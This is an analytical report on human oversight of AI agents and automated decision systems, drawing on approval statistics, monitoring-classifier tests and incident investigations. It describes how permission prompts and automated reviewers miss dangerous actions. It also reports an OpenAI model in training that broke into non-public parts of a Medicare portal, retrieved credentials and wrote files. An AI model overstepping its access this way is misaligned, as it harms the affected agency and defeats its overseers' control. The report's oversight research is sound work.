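Over time, Mitchell and colleagues expect the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified plans that are even easier to approve without thinking.

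The paper contains no new data. There is good evidence that attention falls during long sessions, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner and includes self-reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays. An organisation has to know which problem it has, because a break will help a tired engineer but not one who has forgotten how the database works and needs practice. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened to any particular agent.

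They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is under way. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. Usage data can at least show whether people change their habits.

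### What developers have counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and its public programming interface. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives further figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own research organisation, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers AI research and development at Google DeepMind.

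| What the company counted | Whose work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that ran without any manual approval | Claude Code users | About 20% for new users, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | Claude Code users | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones |
| Permission requests that users approved | Claude Code users | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | Claude Code users | 39% |
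| Successful tasks with at least one human intervention, among tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | OpenAI's research organisation | Over half |
| Code submissions with fewer than three rounds of human instruction | Google DeepMind | 11.9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop. The first two rows, which Blockchain News reported from the February study, show that experienced users both approve more automatically and interrupt more often. A change in how people supervise could explain both. Users who approve each command can refuse one at the prompt, but once they switch the prompts off, they can only interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people paid no more attention than before.

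The rise is also small. Experienced users still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder concluded that they "don't intervene much more often". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in a copy published by The Greek Courier, explains that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the move to automatic approval may reflect users adjusting the settings to their taste. People who disliked working this way may also have stopped using the tool long before their 750th session.

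Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The count alone doesn't show whether the agent needed less help or staff watched it less closely. According to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the agent stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the October report, explains Google's figure: AI wrote most of the code in 91.3% of changes, but only 11.9% of submissions counted as fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts. The cutoff is three rounds of instruction, so the figure measures how much people steered the work, not how many mistakes they caught. An engineer who typed three short requests and never read the code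 would count as involved, while one who gave a single instruction and checked every line would not.

OpenAI's count has a similar limit. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. An intervention might have corrected a serious error or only told the agent which file to use. The figure covers successful tasks, so it also doesn't measure how often people failed to rescue a task that was going wrong.

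All three companies have an interest in how people read these numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published its August figures to justify a change that lets the agent run for longer. It reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted the new mode submit about 25% more code changes. OpenAI wants to show that its agents do serious research and that people remain in charge of it.

Google's report cites continued human involvement as evidence for its finding that AI has not significantly accelerated its research and development from end to end. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts can both be accurate, because a company can emphasise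 the human contribution in a safety report and the AI's contribution in an interview.

### Fatigue or well-placed trust

As with VioGén, the 97% approval rate alone can't establish that people approve commands without reading them, though Anthropic draws roughly that conclusion in its August article. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it had linked an earlier rate of 93% to approval fatigue. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9% of commands. Many of the 3% that users reject are probably just clumsy or unwanted.

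The 97% rate also covers only the requests that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow certain shell commands automatically. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules are broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The rate therefore partly excludes the people least willing to review commands.

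Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they do not approve everything out of habit. They see a plan before the agent has done much work, and can easily tell whether it matches what they wanted. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also finds the February data more nuanced than the idea that nobody reviews anything. On this more favourable reading, experienced users sensibly ignore routine commands and save their attention for the plan, the result and moments when something looks wrong.

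That strategy protects them only if they notice a dangerous command when one appears. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who coded in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect.

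The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused 6 that the reviewer had allowed. If either could have blocked a command, 943 would have been blocked, so the human check would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, the decline that Mitchell and colleagues would expect. But they missed about 83% even early on, so rest breaks would not fix most of the problem. The testers may have assumed the commands were safe, not understood them, or felt they had nothing to lose in someone else's test environment.

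That last possibility is the main reason to be cautious about the result, because an engineer whose own database is at risk might review commands more carefully. The comparison is also incomplete without a count of the harmless commands each reviewer refused.

Even so, the result is strong enough that a bank shouldn't rely on step-by-step approval to stop rare dangerous commands unless its own engineers have caught planted ones. Users may well be right to concentrate on plans. The feedback loop also looks more worrying, because if people approve about 86% of dangerous commands and 97% of all commands, a developer can learn very little from their approval about which actions were safe. The two rates come from different groups of people, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

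The experiment can't support the claim that supervising agents makes people worse at it over months or years. To test that claim, researchers would have to plant the same commands in the work of new and long-standing users and account for differences in their skill. The February study shows that experienced users interrupt more often, but not whether they interrupt at the right moments.

### How much a person can read

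Careful reviewers also do not have time to watch everything agents do. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers could follow about a third of that running time if they did nothing else, and about 4% if they spent one hour a day on it.

An agent's running time is only a rough guide to how long its output takes to read. The agent may spend part of that time waiting for another program, which leaves nothing to read, or it may produce text much faster than a person reads. OpenAI also reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, counting the helper agents that their agents start. Users may therefore be expected to check the work of agents they never instructed.

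The longest single runs are getting longer too. In the February study, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. Only one turn in 1,000 lasts that long, but those are the turns in which an agent can do the most before anyone responds. If an agent took one action every ten seconds for 45 minutes, and an engineer needed 20 seconds to understand each action, the 270 actions would take 90 minutes to check. The engineer could keep up with half of them, or an eighth if four such agents were running at once.

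These numbers are invented except for the 45 minutes, because none of the three companies has reported what share of its agents' output people read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some idea of the scale, putting Claude's share of the company's code at more than 80% as of May 2026. Separate Anthropic research found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so even a brief check of every action would take up a large part of many people's jobs.

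More reading time might not be enough either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Asking people less often

If people can't examine everything, an organisation has to choose what they examine. The simplest rule is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, which is close to the checkpoints that Singapore's framework recommends. The bank's agent could copy files freely but would need approval before deleting any.

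Deciding in advance which actions belong on the list still takes technical knowledge. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. An engineer who saw only a request to assign a billing role might have approved it. The role is easy to revoke, but revoking it would not undo any misuse that had already happened.

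Narrower permissions leave people with fewer mistakes to catch. An agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, can't reach the bank's live systems, so its errors stay in the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because people have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The person's work shifts from watching the agent to setting its limits, which matches what Baum and Laux call the anticipatory mode of oversight. But the broad rules that many Claude Code users wrote suggest that people often widen those limits.

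Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related actions in batches. The agent finishes a logical unit of work, such as one year's loan files, then shows the engineer everything it has changed. The engineer can see how the changes fit together and is interrupted less often. Batch review only suits work the bank can still reverse, so irreversible actions still need approval.

Automated review goes further by giving most approvals to another AI system. In Anthropic's version, Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project and actions that only read data go ahead without a check. A classifier checks all other actions against the user's instructions and a list of forbidden actions. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

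Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so people who preferred manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

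In an earlier test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a code submission does not authorise an agent to overwrite the submission's history. Users of auto mode therefore need to be precise about what they allow and specify which systems the classifier should treat as trusted.

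The classifier in that test also ran on one of Anthropic's models, so the agent and its reviewer may share blind spots. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice is sensible, but the 13.6% result gives little reason to expect an ordinary permission prompt to be enough for such a review.

Automated review might help most by making each remaining request more likely to need the engineer's attention. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous and the classifier catches 83% of them. It would block about 48 actions per 10,000, including 8 dangerous ones. If it sent all 48 to the engineer, about one request in six would involve a dangerous action, compared with one in 1,000 if the engineer had to approve everything. About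 two dangerous actions would still go ahead without anyone seeing them.

To find out whether people use such requests well, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors, checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and checking whether people ask for more information when more is at stake. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could turn it into performance scores, and that people may start working to improve the measurements. They also want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's output, which would exclude the engineer who wants the loan files moved by Friday and most people who use a coding agent for their own work.

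Nobody in these sources has tested whether an engineer who sees 48 requests examines them better than one who sees 10,000. Anthropic could adapt its experiment to test this by giving one group of testers every request and another group only those the classifier had blocked. Both groups would need to see some harmless commands, so that the researchers could count how often testers wrongly refused them.

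## What incident investigations found about the human role

Investigators of an accident or scandal start with the harm and work back to the people who might have prevented it. They can often obtain records that companies rarely publish, such as video of the person on watch, but the quality of the evidence varies greatly. A US federal agency reconstructed one of the four cases below to the hundredth of a second, while the evidence for another comes mainly from press reports and the allegations in a lawsuit.

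### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame or liability, described what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

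One operator sat in the driver's seat. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had the authority she needed, because braking or steering switched the system off at once.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
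| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed the classification repeatedly, without predicting a collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, then held back braking for one second without an alert | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off | Began to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

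The software failed to predict the woman's path partly because it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. Uber also hadn't designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely met pedestrians who did this, and they trained with motorised dummies that simulated them. The one-second delay was meant to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. During that second, Uber relied on the operator to notice the danger without help.

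The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. It found no evidence of fatigue, and ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge of the system.

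Earlier in the same drive, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, she managed the handover but failed at error detection. A company that looked only at how operators responded to alerts could have concluded that she was doing well. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

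### Who was watching the operator

Uber had specified the operator's role in more detail than most of the frameworks ask for. It had written down her tasks and the position of her hands, trained her for at least three weeks and banned phones. But nobody was assigned to check regularly whether operators could keep following these instructions for hours on a familiar route, and she had completed this one 73 times in autonomous mode.

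Uber could check whether operators followed its phone rule because a camera in each car filmed them. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It therefore knew that phones were a problem, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

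Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, after fitting a tablet that made recording easier. Uber said the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that it also gave the remaining operator more to do and left no one else to watch the road. A second person in the car would also have made it much harder for the operator to watch a television show.

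Uber had also removed a technical safeguard. Its system disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the car had no rule for conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

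The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and not having measures against complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing and weak supervision by Arizona's transport department as contributing factors. It described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

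The legal consequences were less evenly spread. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of the woman's family soon after the crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone only partly fits this outcome. The operator took most of the legal blame for a failure that her employer had made more likely, but she had also broken a clear rule that she could easily have followed.

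When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and limited each operator to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent the supervisor a report. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The first three measures would probably have given the woman who was killed a much better chance if Uber had specified them earlier. The braking might have saved her without any change in the operator's behaviour, which is a reason not to treat the case only as a failure of supervision.

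### Dutch childcare benefits

The Uber operator could have seen the danger by looking up. Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims had a harder task, because they didn't know why they were reviewing a particular family's claim.

The tax authorities used a risk classification model to score how likely each application was to be inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials reviewed applications with high scores, but the system gave them no reason for the score. DutchNews.nl (2021), citing the same research, reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

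An official who doesn't know the reason for a score can't tell whether it reflects a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. This is a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. The official also has little to test the score against, and may take the flag as a sign that something is wrong. Experiments on automation bias make that a reasonable fear, although they don't show how often it happened in Dutch tax offices.

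Officials had considerable power over the families they reviewed. A civil servant investigated those selected, and parents had their benefits suspended and could face heavy fines, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. Officials had much less room to be lenient. The authorities could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error, and the administrative courts upheld this approach for years. Debts sometimes reached six figures, and OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* describes families who fell into poverty, couples who separated and people who died by suicide.

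Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) recounts how tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes, were falsely accused of fraud. Some accusations came from the model, but others began when officials investigated whole childcare agencies and treated every parent who used them as a suspect, so fixing the model would not have protected those families.

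It would have helped to show officials the reasons for each score, require them to record the evidence for any accusation, and give them the authority to clear a family quickly. An official who saw that citizenship had raised a score might have objected. The model would still have been unacceptable, because reviewers can correct only the cases that reach them.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 10,000 Dutch families and 10,000 non-Dutch families apply, and 5% of applications in each group contain an error. The model flags 5% of the Dutch families and 20% of the others, and its choices within each group are no better than chance. Perfect reviewers then clear every flagged family whose application has no error.

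| | Dutch families | Non-Dutch families |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 500 | 500 |
| Applications flagged | 500 | 2,000 |
| Families wrongly accused after review | 0 | 0 |
| Errors found and penalised | 25 | 100 |

The reviewers make no mistakes, and Dutch and non-Dutch families make errors at the same rate, yet four times as many non-Dutch families receive a penalty. Another 1,900 non-Dutch families go through an investigation despite having made no error, compared with 475 Dutch families. Anyone who used these results to evaluate the model might even conclude that it was right to target non-Dutch families. Only someone with authority over the model could have corrected this, so the task belongs to the layer that Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

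For years, the parents bore the consequences. Institutions were later held responsible, on grounds that did not depend on how carefully any individual official had read a file. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the tax authorities, the legislature and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of applicants' nationality.

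### Cigna's bulk denials

The dispute over the US health insurer Cigna concerns whether anyone read the files at all. The central facts remain contested.

In March 2023, reporters at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, which checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna covered the procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file, and could sign many rejections at once. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

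At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections would take doctors about 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. Doctors signed the claims in batches, so the average doesn't show how long they looked at each one, and they may not have looked at most of them individually.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx did not use AI and was a simple way to match codes and pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. This addresses only part of the complaint, because a patient whose claim is rejected may still have to pay the bill.

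In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, alleging that it let an algorithm make decisions that their health plans and state law reserved for doctors. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case and allowed part to continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The ruling therefore did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked or that the company had broken the law.

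If the allegations are accurate, the doctors had the medical knowledge and formal authority to approve a claim but almost no time to use either. By Baum and Laux's causal test, they were in the loop because no rejection went out without a signature, but they did not oversee the decisions. The process would have needed to define what counts as a review, such as opening the file and recording a reason, and allow enough time to do it. A rule that only requires a doctor's decision leaves room to argue that a signature is enough.

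The reported speed doesn't show how many rejections were wrong, so we can't tell from it whether such a rule would have prevented harm. Some claims may have been for procedures that the plan didn't cover, and a careful doctor would have rejected those too. For routine code mismatches, asking the treating doctor for the missing diagnosis before rejecting the claim might work better, because it would correct a clerical error without requiring a second doctor to guess what the first one meant.

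### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an AI agent got into an Australian government system while no one was supervising the task closely enough to stop it. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, for internal use only, without the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

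The model was supposed to answer from published statistics. When it had trouble locating them, it found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to the company statement that Gibson (2026) quotes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

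Nobody at OpenAI or at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next from emails and messages tabled in parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

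| Stage | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The first delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, too many to assign a human supervisor to each one. Automated monitoring could have raised an alarm, but someone would have needed responsibility for responding to it and the authority to stop the run.

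The second delay was deliberate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it had learned that informing them "even with partial information" was better, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI's account was unreliable even after the wait. Its email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month said that the model had retrieved some. An early warning followed by corrections would have been at least as accurate, and would have let the agency start repairs sooner. Anyone else who found the weakness before the agency repaired it could have used it. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

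The third delay happened inside the government. OpenAI's first email, which offered a briefing, went to an address where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia's staff checked that address once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They began to validate the report after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. They told Australia's signals intelligence agency the same day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

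Clearer roles would have shortened the last two delays. OpenAI needed a named person with a duty to notify outsiders within a fixed time of discovering an incident, and a list of people to call. A three-day limit would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks. Services Australia needed a rule for when a report to its public inbox should go straight to senior staff. Even if these measures had worked perfectly, the government would still have learned nothing for 54 days.

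Neither change would have prevented the breach itself. OpenAI had connected a model with reduced safeguards to the live internet, and the portal let outsiders run commands without a password. The remedies were to restrict the model's access and repair the portal. OpenAI has since added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. These measures are close to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight.

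Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI incidents of this kind. In November the government announced plans to require reports and create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The plan goes further than the recommendation behind it, which was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". That recommendation came from a rapid review. The government accepted the review's 18 recommendations but did not publish its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

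OpenAI apologised in its statement *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. It is also considering a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. A duty to report within a fixed time would address the 29-day delay more directly than a new offence, although it can apply only once the company knows what its agent has done.

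### Why four failures give no failure rate

These four failures are very weak evidence of how often human checks fail, because the cases came to public attention only when something went badly wrong. When an operator brakes in time or an official clears an innocent family, no investigation or scandal follows.

The Uber case shows how much information is missing for calculating how often human supervision fails. The company's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Dividing one death by 50,000 trips would give the rate of fatal crashes, not of failed supervision. Calculating the rate of failed supervision would require knowing how often the software got into trouble that only an operator could fix. If operators had failed once in 10 such situations on the route, their failure rate would be 10%, but if they had failed once in 1,000, it would be 0.1%.

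Harmless lapses are missing from the public record too. On her first loop that night, the Uber operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. No harm resulted, and nobody would have known about the lapse without the later crash. Some harmful failures also stay hidden, as the Medicare breach nearly did. Because case reports leave out both successes and failures, it isn't safe to assume that the true failure rate is lower than it appears from the headlines.

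Investigators also judge events in hindsight. Once they know that a woman was crossing the road, they can easily pick out the two to four seconds in which an operator could have reacted. The NTSB allowed for hindsight better than most, by considering where drivers normally look on a curve and checking the view at night. It's harder to allow for it when judging a decision such as removing the second operator, which Uber made months earlier for reasons that may have seemed sensible.

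Case reports are much better at showing how a check can fail, and one well-documented case can be enough to disprove an assumption. The Tempe crash showed that training, a written rule and full authority don't guarantee attention. An organisation can use such a case to ask whether its own arrangement has the same weakness, even if it can't estimate how likely that weakness is to cause harm.

To estimate a rate, an organisation would have to record the catches as well. Uber already had part of what it needed. When an operator took over from the system, the tablet showed two buttons, one for a potentially dangerous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the car. Uber could have compared the number of times operators pressed the first button with a random sample of driving data and video from the cars' existing cameras, looking for moments when an operator should have taken over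 and didn't.

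## Surveys and audits of what organisations do

Unlike accident investigations, surveys and audits also cover organisations where nothing has gone badly wrong, but many record only what organisations say about themselves. Most of the public data concern whether oversight roles exist on paper. An organisation can create such a role without giving it to anyone who has time for it, or appoint a capable person without measuring how many errors that person catches.

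### What US agencies report about operators

US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses that excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, which classed 445 of those uses as high-impact. Memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to the high-impact systems they had fully deployed, or stop using them.

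The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides what agencies have to report, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) contains nine questions on risk management for each deployed high-impact system. Agencies have to state whether they have established "sufficient and periodic training" for operators, whether the system has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, and whether people can appeal. They don't have to state whether anyone oversees the system, or who does, although OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight. The resulting inventory therefore can't show how many high-impact systems have an overseer.

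*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which AI Analytics built from OMB's data file and last updated in August 2026, counts the answers for all 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | 45 (10%) | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 (8%) | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 (4%) | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The register labels the second safeguard "human failsafe", but OMB's question doesn't mention a person, so an automatic shutdown could qualify.

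The blanks don't show that agencies did nothing, because the 445 uses include pilots and systems still in development, for which agencies don't have to answer these questions. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the think tank Brookings, counted deployed systems separately and found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

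Some agencies filled the gaps later. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has 215 of the 445 uses, completed all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems around the April deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. OMB's central file may not include such late answers, so the true number of systems with operator training could be much higher than 45.

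Even from a complete set of answers, we would learn little about the operators. For example, the hospital with the head CT tool could truthfully report that it had established training and a fail-safe even if it had not yet filled in its pass mark and minimum test result.

### Extensions, waivers and downgrades

Agencies can also get more time, waive a requirement or decide that a system isn't high-impact. Under the previous rules, 206 of 227 uses in the 2024 inventory that could affect people's rights or safety had received extensions of up to a year, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Brookings counts 351 such uses for that year, so the share across the whole inventory may have been different. The government reported in *AI in Action* that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses by mid-December 2024, so many of the extensions were probably for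 other requirements, such as independent evaluation.

Few waivers have been made public. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 agency compliance plans. Most described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had approved one. Around the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop found a waiver at Los Alamos National Laboratory for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The waiver covered independent review, not training or the fail-safe. The laboratory's parent department did not class the tool as high-impact.

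Agencies need fewer waivers if they can take systems out of the high-impact category. Brookings matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Agencies upgraded another eight uses. The 2025 inventory also contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

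The "principal basis" test matters for human oversight because an agency can argue that an employee makes the decision and the AI only informs them. By that reasoning, Spain's VioGén might not be high-impact, even though police officers rarely change its risk levels. M-25-21 is meant to prevent this by telling agencies to judge the AI's output whether or not a person oversees the decision. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all.

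Some of the downgrades may be correct, but they can make it harder to check what an agency does. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its inventory in July 2026, three months late. Its border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its list of safeguards for the tool. Its immigration enforcement agency moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, although the reader had been in use since September 2025, and removed the safeguard entries, which had all been marked "in progress". FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes both agencies' changes. The public can no longer tell whether operators receive the same training as before.

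### A chatbot without a safety reviewer

Auditors can look beyond an agency's own answers. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) examined two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which VA staff may use with patient information. It found that the VA had not classed either as high-impact. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and emphasised that users were responsible for how they used them.

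The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text, such as a draft entry for a patient's record. They found 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues, of which 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes. Another VA tool, Ambient AI Scribe, listens to appointments and drafts notes. The VA classed it as high-impact, so it needed testing, monitoring and additional human oversight. Doctors could also get draft notes from a chatbot, which did not come with those safeguards.

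Each clinician who used the chatbots was both their operator and, in practice, their only overseer. The VA offered general training and tips, but it could not identify which records AI had helped to write. The inspectors searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. It seems unlikely that the chatbots had never contributed to an error or a near miss. A study that VA OIG cites found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical documentation, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The VA's official for AI and patient safety said staff might file a report under the patient's outcome without recording that a chatbot was involved.

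The review is good evidence that the VA relied on clinicians without collecting the information needed to check their work. It does not show how well clinicians caught the chatbots' errors, because the inspectors interviewed leaders and examined documents but did not test clinicians.

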